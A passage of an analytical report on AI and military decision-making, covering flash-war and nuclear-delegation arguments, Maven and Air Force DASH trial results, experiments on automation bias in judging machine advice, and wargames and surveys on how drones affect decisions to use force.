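Both arguments leave open why a government would give machines so much authority. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offered an answer in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, he focuses on the greater operational speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them. A state may accept the reduced control because it fears lacking that speed.

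Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies the argument to nuclear-armed states. In this account, AI makes conventional war faster, or leaders believe that it does. They worry that they will lose too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill them first. They therefore adopt postures that need less deliberation, such as *launch on warning* (firing before the enemy's missiles land) and *pre-delegation* (authorising subordinates in advance to fire under certain conditions). Leaders would take these steps to preserve deterrence, but the steps make it easier for a false alarm to start a war.

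The Soviet Union built a system like this without machine learning. By most accounts, if the system, called Perimeter, detected a nuclear attack, it would check for a response from the General Staff. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Competition can push states to delegate decisions to machines even when they would rather not. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than humans can react. He then conceded that a rival might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", in which case the United States would have to decide how to compete. Scharre thinks this could become an arms race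 in speed, much as high-frequency trading forced other traders to speed up.

Some states feel the pressure more than others. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of a Horowitz seminar, reports his view that leaders are more likely to automate their nuclear systems when they doubt their weapons would survive an attack. Fighting at machine speed can also make a country lose faster, which gives a cautious government a reason to keep people involved.

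Horowitz himself gives several reasons to doubt the argument. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they dislike giving up control, especially of nuclear weapons. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own options in a crisis. Nuclear war plans already cover a conventional war that is going badly when time is short, so a quicker defeat wouldn't necessarily produce a new kind of decision. But he also notes that speed encourages snap judgements, and that people who trust a machine too much may stop looking for its mistakes. He concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question for nuclear weapons.

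A government might also deliberately delegate attack decisions to machines as a threat. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that will attack any ship that comes within a set distance. If an approaching fleet knows that the vessels reliably do this, it has a clear reason to stop, and no nervous officer can start a battle early. Sacks considers this the most stable case, but reliable vessels will also attack a ship that crosses the line by mistake. If the vessels are unpredictable and the warning is unclear, neither side knows what will happen when a ship approaches.

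### Flight time and the extra minute

All these arguments treat decisions as the slow part of a war, but weapons also take time to arrive, and until they do the enemy has no damage to respond to. The reaction time in the flash-war formula should therefore cover the whole reaction, including the weapon's flight, unless the machines respond to the launch itself. With the same three minutes for human intervention, some invented but plausible figures give very different results:

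| What the two sides are using | Time for each reaction | Reactions in three minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs on a computer network | 0.1 seconds | 1,800 |
| Armed drones a short distance apart | 5 seconds | 36 |
| Short-range missiles | 1 minute | 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 10 minutes | None |

Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. When a missile is on its way, and the response has to be complete before it lands:

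time to decide = flight time − detection time − response time

Suppose a missile is ten minutes away, the warning system needs two minutes to detect it, and forces need two minutes to carry out an order. That leaves the leader six minutes to decide. If better software cuts detection to one minute, the leader has seven.

But the leader gains that minute only by using it to deliberate. If the staff still expect an answer six minutes after the alarm, the forces respond a minute earlier and nobody has thought any longer than before. The enemy can also eliminate the gain with a missile that arrives sooner. If it arrived in eight minutes, the leader would have only five to decide, even with the better software.

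How detection gets faster also matters. If a computer processes the same radar data more quickly, the leader gains a minute without losing any reliability. If it saves that minute by raising the alarm after seeing half as much data, the warning is less reliable, which is Schelling's seagull problem again. The leader would then have to use some of the extra time to find out whether the alarm was real.

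*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Washington research centre CSIS, objects more broadly that writers on flash wars have relied on scenarios and literature reviews instead of testing their claims. It also argues that they overlook how better information can calm a crisis. Scharre partly agrees. He told Rodriguez that AI might make it harder to assemble forces for a surprise attack, and pointed to the satellite imagery and other intelligence that revealed Russia's preparations before it invaded Ukraine. In Schelling's model, making surprise harder would reduce the reward for striking first.

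But more analysis helps only if the information is sound. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise US attack from signs such as blood bank supplies. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports, so, according to Scharre, they fed it bogus data. A faster computer would have reached the wrong estimate sooner. An AI system would also have hardly any real surprise attacks to train on or be tested against.

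### Where each argument is strongest

The flash-war argument fits cyber operations best, because software has no flight time and, as Scharre says, attacks already move at machine speed. Leaders would usually still have time to think before answering a network intrusion with missiles. The dangerous exception is a program that spreads into the computers that control a state's nuclear forces. That state might mistake it for preparation for a first strike, even if the attacker never meant it to spread there.

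For drones at close range, the argument depends on weapons that armed forces have barely begun to use. According to Scharre, the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine are mostly remote-controlled and don't coordinate with each other, and he expects the shift to cooperative swarms to take decades. If two such swarms faced each other across a border, the short flight time would give each side little time to react. The swarms would soon run out of batteries and ammunition, but the two governments might already be at war by then.

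Armed forces already delegate air defence in the way Horowitz describes, using systems such as Aegis. The case for machine speed is strong here and the risk of escalation fairly low, since the system fires at objects coming towards it. The risk grows if the system also shoots back at whoever fired. Altmann and Sauer note that some defences can already target the source of incoming fire, which may be on the enemy's territory.

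The flight time of nuclear weapons is a strong reason to doubt that a nuclear warning would start a flash war. During the Cold War, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, which left people time to recognise false alarms, including the Soviet one of 1983. First-strike pressure and delegation are more serious concerns, and both depend on whether a government believes its weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make the oceans transparent enough to expose missile submarines. He also doubts that an attacker could destroy a large force of mobile launchers, because it would have to track them all at once and they could move before the weapons arrived.

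Conventional attacks could still put nuclear forces at risk, because some countries' conventional and nuclear forces share radars and command posts. Laird imagines a war around 2030 in which NATO, while trying to drive back an invasion, sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Moscow might mistake the attack for the start of a campaign to disable its nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use some of them while it still could. This would be inadvertent escalation, and the swarms' speed would leave NATO less time to explain what it was doing.

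## Trials and experiments on speed, accuracy and trust in machine advice

The earlier calculations about tempo and error used invented numbers because real ones are scarce. Armed forces have published some results from exercises and software trials, mostly on how quickly a staff works and how few people it needs. Academic researchers have measured how often people accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The two groups studied different people doing different tasks, so their figures are hard to combine.

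### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known figure about Maven is that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps achieved this reduction. Soldiers and programmers developed its version of Maven together in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where they practised every step from finding a target to firing at it. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

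Probasco writes that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of a US cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with the support of more than 2,000. That cell has a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. She does not give the number of targets per hour, an error rate or a breakdown of what the 2,000 did. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, attended one exercise, and used data that the corps supplied as a partner in the research. Her claim is an informed judgement, not the result of a controlled test, and it compares an exercise with a war.

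The figure describes a saving in staff. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 in the same time, each does 100 times as much, but the missile doesn't arrive any sooner. Researchers sometimes confuse this with a saving in time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did what 2,000 did in 2003. They add that the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, didn't go especially well.

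Maven may well save time too, but this comparison can't show how much. As of 2024, Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that pace, as in the earlier example, each member of a staff of about 20 would have little more than a minute per decision.

### Maven's accuracy in 2024

As of 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects in the corps's own evaluations, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year, reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

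People review what the software finds, so these figures don't mean that 40 percent of strikes would have hit the wrong thing. The figures also don't distinguish between overlooking a target and labelling something else as one. An analyst may still find a missile launcher that the software overlooks, but if the software labels a fuel lorry as a launcher, the driver may die unless a reviewer catches the mistake. Two systems that both score 60 percent could differ greatly in how often they make the second kind of mistake.

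Software also examines images much faster than a person can. In an invented example, an analyst examines 100 images and gets 84 right while the software examines 10,000 and gets 6,000 right. The software correctly identifies many more objects, but it also makes 4,000 mistakes, and the analyst would need 100 times as long to check all its results. In practice, people check only some of the results closely, so the number of mistakes they catch depends largely on how they choose which ones to check.

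Reviewers can use the software's own confidence score to choose which proposals to check closely, but that score can be badly wrong. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. A reviewer who hurried through proposals with high scores would have missed most of that tool's mistakes.

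Probasco reports that soldiers at Scarlet Dragon sometimes noticed the software performing worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. In some cases operators switched algorithms off because they had become less accurate. Both responses depended on people noticing the problem, which is harder at 1,000 decisions an hour.

No newer accuracy figures for Maven are public, though the 60 percent is probably out of date, since image recognition and the software around it have changed a good deal in two years. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap between the software and the analysts has closed, widened or reversed. They blame weak independent testing. The Pentagon relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the software, and its main office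 for operational testing lost about half its staff in 2025. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. At the conference where an official announced this, another praised Maven for helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, which is a measure of output rather than accuracy.

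### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has said more about planning software. In 2025 it ran three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each trial, several teams of programmers built tools within about two weeks for one part of an air battle manager's job, which is to direct aircraft during a fight. The Air Force then compared the tools' results with those of people working unaided.

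| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can and may be done about an object, from attack to rescue | People using the software decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions; similar errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | People: 3 plans in 16 minutes. Software: 10 plans in 8 seconds | Accuracy similar to people's, but not every plan would work |
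| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan complete courses of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People: 48% usable. Best tool: 97% usable |

The first trial comes closest to measuring what a commander would want to know, because it tested people and software together. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because they always did the unaided round first, some of the improvement may have come from practice, but it is very unlikely that practice alone made them seven times faster.

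In the second trial, people took a little over five minutes per plan and the software took 0.8 seconds, making it about 400 times faster, according to a calculation in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But a commander needs one good plan, and somebody has to check the candidates. If an officer spends a minute on each of the software's ten plans, the job takes just over ten minutes instead of 16, which is 1.6 times faster. Checking just the three most promising plans would make the job about five times faster.

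Checking matters here because the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", as Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and spotting them takes some expertise. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more positive and described the software as about as accurate as people. It also reported that 70 percent of the recommendations were valid in one case, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if the people's plans often failed as well.

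Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A person who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to read those for one problem. Nobody will do that during a battle, so the software has to choose a few to show.

In the third trial, only 48 percent of the options that people devised were usable, against 97 percent for the best tool, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, the official in charge, gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background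 documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered some of the material. The team behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could use them.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general. A fairer one would use the average tool or the best group of people, but the Air Force hasn't published either figure. The 97 percent figure also isn't proof that the developers fixed the weather errors from the second trial, because the simulation did not fully include weather. The organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

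Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that devising courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The steps surely don't take equal time, but if they did, making this one instantaneous would save less than 8 percent of the total time. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. That seems a fair description of what the trials measured. The software can produce a decent first draft very quickly, but how long it takes to finish and approve that draft is still mostly unknown.

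The Air Force has continued the trials. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a 2026 trial again showed faster decisions, but does not say how long decisions took or what share of the plans were usable.

### Who changes their mind after advice from a machine

Reviewers can misjudge machine advice in two ways. *Automation bias* means accepting advice despite having enough information to see that it is wrong, which in a targeting cell could let a mistaken strike through. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting advice that is right. This could also kill civilians, for example if a reviewer ignored a correct warning that a building was a school.

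Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback, then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was extensively tested or still being tested.

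Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. Participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

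Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since half the advice was right. The curve describes how willing people are to defer to the advice, and only part of that is automation bias. If a targeting staff with moderate knowledge of AI changed its answers more often than other staffs, it might be making more mistakes or correcting more of them.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. Their main analysis included only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

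| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second row are low because they seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. Each of the 702 members of the public played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice. That gives about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. The advice was wrong in about half of them, or roughly 800, and the public followed it in 143, or about 18 percent. For the cadets, the rate was nearly 8 percent, with 20 mistakes in about 260 rounds.

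The adjusted rates in the last row come from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Allowing for these differences barely changes the result, so the rates are higher mostly because they leave out the other rounds. They are also more useful for judging a reviewer, because they measure how often the person goes along with the software when it is wrong.

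The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in about 800 of the public's rounds, 718 rejections would mean that people rejected it 90 percent of the time, and the cadets would have rejected it almost as often. That is implausible, because the cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and must often have reached the right answer before they saw the advice. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even if the advice agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. These counts don't support their conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

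The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets were less than half as likely as the young members of the public to follow it. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them. The young members of the public hardly responded to either the adviser's testing or its type.

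Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. There is some reason to doubt this, because knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once their model allowed for other factors. The difference could also come from when the tests were held or who took part. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI mistakes, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were all students at one American institution and mostly men, whereas the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets emailed by the course director took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets' result also rests on only 20 mistakes, so the plausible range for their adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

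The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. People can also miss a danger because the machine didn't warn them about it. In targeting, someone could approve a strike because no warning about a nearby clinic appeared on the screen.

### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

People deferred far more in an experiment where they couldn't check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine they were operating an armed drone, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember what the symbol had been. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant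 could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinions were random. Participants didn't know this, but the robot had told them it could make mistakes. In the first experiment, 135 people interacted with a robot in the room or a projection of it, and they changed their answer 58 percent of the time when it disagreed with them. In the second, 423 people took part online and changed their answer 67 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them.

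Giving way to the robot made participants much less accurate. The first group initially got 72 percent right, but only 54 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second group, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. Most of the first answers were correct, so giving way did more harm than good.

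The participants who changed their answers were less confident at the start than those who kept them. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for the others. A more humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed text. People were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they kept some caution about killing even though they trusted the robot too much.

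The gap between 8 percent for the cadets and 58 or 67 percent here is partly due to different ways of counting. Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed. The cadets' figure also includes rounds in which both the cadet's first answer and the advice were wrong, so the cadet had no correct answer to abandon. If cadets first got about 77 percent right, as they did in the practice rounds, then they gave up a correct answer in roughly 11 percent of disagreements. The same calculation gives about 35 percent for the public. The gap remains large, although these are rough estimates because the practice rounds had no time limit.

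Much of the rest probably comes from what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide to the shapes. In the drone task, the evidence was gone and they had only an unreliable memory of it. The drone experiment therefore shows how much people rely on a machine when they lack the information to see that its advice is wrong. It doesn't fit the strict definition of automation bias, which requires that they have that information. A reviewer who receives coordinates and a confidence score but has no time to open the imagery is in a similar position.

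### The effect of time pressure

None of these experiments isolates the effect of speed. In the aircraft test, the harder rounds cut the time from ten seconds to seven, and they also hid one of the aircraft's features completely, while the easier rounds hid features only partly. Horowitz and Kahn found that people in the large survey changed their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The shorter time, the hidden feature or both may have caused this. The harder rounds also came last, so tiredness or practice could have contributed.

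The hidden feature is a serious complication, because if someone can't see the tail that distinguishes a friend from an enemy, more time won't help, and following the adviser may be sensible. The West Point comparison avoids this problem by using only the easier rounds, but those all had the same ten-second limit, so it can't show the effect of changing the limit. Holbrook and colleagues showed their images very briefly but let participants take as long as they liked to decide. Participants in the third DASH trial worked under heavy time pressure, but the published results don't compare them with a group that had more time.

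Horowitz and Kahn didn't separate the effects of time and difficulty because they thought earlier research had firmly established that both affect how people use automated advice. The size of the effect could still differ a lot between a targeting cell and another job, and its direction isn't obvious. A hurried reviewer might accept the machine's answer because checking takes too long, or stick with a first impression because there is no time to consider the advice.

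A test of speed alone would show everyone the same images and advice, and randomly give each person ten seconds, a minute or ten minutes to decide. If people followed wrong advice in 18 percent of cases with ten seconds and 6 percent with a minute, a commander would know roughly how much the extra 50 seconds reduced this error. If the rate was the same at a minute and at ten minutes, the extra nine minutes would not have reduced it further. The test would also need to record how often people rejected right advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything never follows wrong advice.

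### From a screen task to a targeting cell

Short screen tasks can show what changes people's behaviour, because researchers can alter one thing at random and keep the rest the same. Researchers also know the right answer, which an investigator in a war may never learn. The cadets, for example, paid attention to whether an adviser was well tested, which suggests that honest information about a system's test results could help reviewers decide when to rely on it, if they receive that information.

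The error rates themselves don't transfer to a targeting cell. Cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and the survey took them about 12 minutes, whereas a targeting shift lasts hours. Real staff can request another image, ask a colleague or check a no-strike list, and several people may review the same target. If two reviewers each followed wrong advice 18 percent of the time and judged independently, both would do so only about 3 percent of the time. But a second reviewer who sees that the first agreed with the software is hardly judging independently.

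The experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work, because participants in both had to answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing a list from Maven sees the software's proposal first. Holbrook and colleagues point to research on meal planning in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI. They suggest that a period of deliberation before the advice appears might do the same for life-or-death choices. Asking for an independent judgement first might improve reviews of Maven's lists, but it would also use up some of the time the software had saved.

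The advice in both experiments was also wrong about half the time. Useful targeting software would be wrong much less often, which can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Less careful review can therefore offset part of the gain from better software. In a hypothetical case, 10 percent of the software's proposals are wrong and reviewers miss a fifth of those, so two wrong proposals in every hundred get through. If better software is wrong 3 percent of the time but reviewers relax and miss three-fifths of the errors, 1.8 in every hundred still get through. A test with random advice could not detect this effect.

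Armed forces also decide how reviewers should behave. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from senior officers' decisions, not a reviewer's bias. Experiments on individuals can't measure this, so they suggest experiments with whole teams. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and research centres, including experiments on how closely operators check the software's output at wartime speed.

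## Wargames and surveys on the decision to use force

The experiments on machine advice tested people checking an image. A commander or president faces a different choice, such as whether to answer an attack at all. Real cases are too rare and too secret to compare many of them, so researchers use wargames, in which people play out a hypothetical conflict under set rules, and surveys that ask people what they would do. They study whether leaders use force more readily when none of their own people are at risk, and whether fast systems lead them to go further than they intended. There is much more evidence on the first question.

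### Losing a drone and losing a crew

For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the United States supports a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

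| Recommended response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Troops into Katunia for remains or wreckage | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one player said. Players who had lost a crew sounded angrier, but they too mostly discussed practical matters, such as how to deter the next attack and whether the United States would look weak. They also chose targets that would limit Katunian casualties. On one team, an officer wanted to move forces into place first and strike only if Katunia didn't change its behaviour. His teammates overruled him, and the team settled on hitting a single missile site from friendly airspace.

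Chance is an unlikely explanation for so clean a split, even with only seven games. If three of the teams would have struck whichever aircraft they lost, and the other four would not have, the chance of exactly those three being in the crewed games would be 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. The games are much weaker evidence of how often teams would strike. Even if half of all such teams would strike over a lost drone, there would be about a 6 percent chance that none of four teams did.

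An MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, so the teams that lost a crew also lost a more expensive aircraft, but they never mentioned the money. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't account for the whole difference.

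Russia behaved similarly in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The players all had military backgrounds, and elected leaders might care more than they did about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg (2019) explains in *Game of Drones* that having nobody play the opposing state, Katunia, made the games easier to run but removed the interaction between opponents. The games therefore measured only the first response to an attack, not the series of responses that makes up an escalating crisis.

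### More incidents, milder responses

If a government responds calmly to losing a drone, its rivals have less reason to hold their fire. Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone for this reason. Governments also send drones to places where they wouldn't risk a crew. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), an article about his later book, gives a recent example of drones and crewed aircraft being treated differently. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

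Drones could cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey experiment by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, that measured both effects. The survey had 259 American respondents, recruited online. Half read about a territorial dispute involving drones, and half read about one involving crewed aircraft.

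| Share who approved of | Drone version | Crewed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of loss | 52% | 42%, or possibly 10% |
| Shooting down the other side's aircraft | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the next enemy aircraft, crewed or not, after losing one of their own | 23% | 64% |

The first row has two figures for crewed aircraft because the published text is inconsistent. It says support for sending them was lower "by 10 percent", but calls the 27-point gap in the second row "much smaller" than the gap in the first. Support may have dropped *to* 10 percent.

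This matters when the effects are combined. As a rough illustration, treat the approval rates as probabilities and multiply them:

chance of a reprisal = chance of sending the aircraft × chance that the enemy shoots it down × chance of retaliating

The resulting chance of a reprisal is 8.6 percent with drones. With crewed aircraft, it is 12.1 percent if 42 percent of respondents would send them, but 2.9 percent if 10 percent would. Drones therefore make a reprisal less likely on the first reading of the survey and about three times as likely on the second.

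Willingness to retaliate was 2.8 times lower for a downed drone than for a downed crewed aircraft. If survey approval is treated as the probability that a government will retaliate, though it isn't really one, drones would increase the total number of reprisals only if they led to more than 2.8 times as many shootdowns. A government that sends a crewed aircraft once a year might send a drone every week. The survey asked about a single decision, so it can't show whether governments would send drones more often.

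CNAS put the same questions to 656 people with an interest in security, about half of whom had served in the military, and their answers about retaliation were very close to those of the American public. But the restraint may vary by country. The 263 respondents in India were much more willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone, and the difference between their answers for drones and for crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that the long dispute over Kashmir may have made such clashes seem more normal.

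### Whether drones increase support for a strike

A leader deciding whether to start a military operation has to consider support at home. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) starts from the theory that war's costs give both sides a reason to settle. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Each expects 30 from a war, so both prefer any deal that gives the first state between 30 and 70 to fighting. If drones reduce that state's cost to 5, it expects 45 from a war, and the range of deals both prefer shrinks to between 45 and 70.

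Walsh and Schulzke used a series of survey experiments to test how drones affect Americans' support for using force, and concluded that they had "important but nuanced effects." Walsh and a different co-author later examined a problem with such experiments. Leaders may choose drones for missions that would be especially dangerous for ground troops, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about a ground raid. Any difference in their support may then reflect the conflict they imagined more than the weapon.

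McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, removed this clue by telling participants that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops. Across three experiments, support for military action did not differ between the two. This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated the effect, especially since Walsh had helped design the original experiment.

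Another survey helps explain why drones can still look so popular. Macdonald and Schneider questioned about 2,000 Americans in November 2015 for *US Public Support for Drones*. Respondents were twice as likely to choose an uncrewed airstrike as a crewed one, and six times as likely when US aircrew would be in danger. But only 25 percent on average preferred uncrewed strikes, while 50 percent supported both kinds, so most people who backed a drone strike would also have backed a crewed one.

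Support for drone strikes also dropped sharply when civilians were at risk. Lawfare describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which support seemed to depend more on civilian deaths than on US military casualties.

These surveys measure opinion at the start of an operation. Walsh and Schulzke note that public support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan declined as military casualties rose. By reducing those casualties, drones could therefore help a leader continue a campaign for years, even if they don't increase initial support.

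### How two presidents chose

In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017), Macdonald and Schneider also estimated how willing George W. Bush and Barack Obama were to take risks during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They scored each president's attitudes from the verbs in his statements and compared how each viewed the risks of crewed and uncrewed weapons. Bush's approach to risk changed with the situation, while Obama's stayed much the same.

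*How Will Trump Wage War?*, an article from early 2017, reports that Obama, who was more cautious than Bush, relied heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed strikes in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

Two presidents are too few to establish a general rule, and Macdonald and Schneider acknowledge that part of the rise came from having more and better drones. The numbers also lack the most important comparison, which is what Obama would have done without drones. He might have sent crewed aircraft to many of the same places, or he might have done nothing. Drones made force more frequent only if he would have done nothing.

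Leaders who are more willing to take risks won't necessarily order fewer drone strikes. Macdonald and Schneider saw early signs that Donald Trump was more willing to take risks than Barack Obama, but they still expected him to keep using drones and thought he might increase airstrikes of every kind.

### Autonomous systems in a simulated Pacific crisis

The studies so far concern remotely piloted drones. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a wargame about autonomous systems, set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea have deployed many of them. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives an account of the moves.

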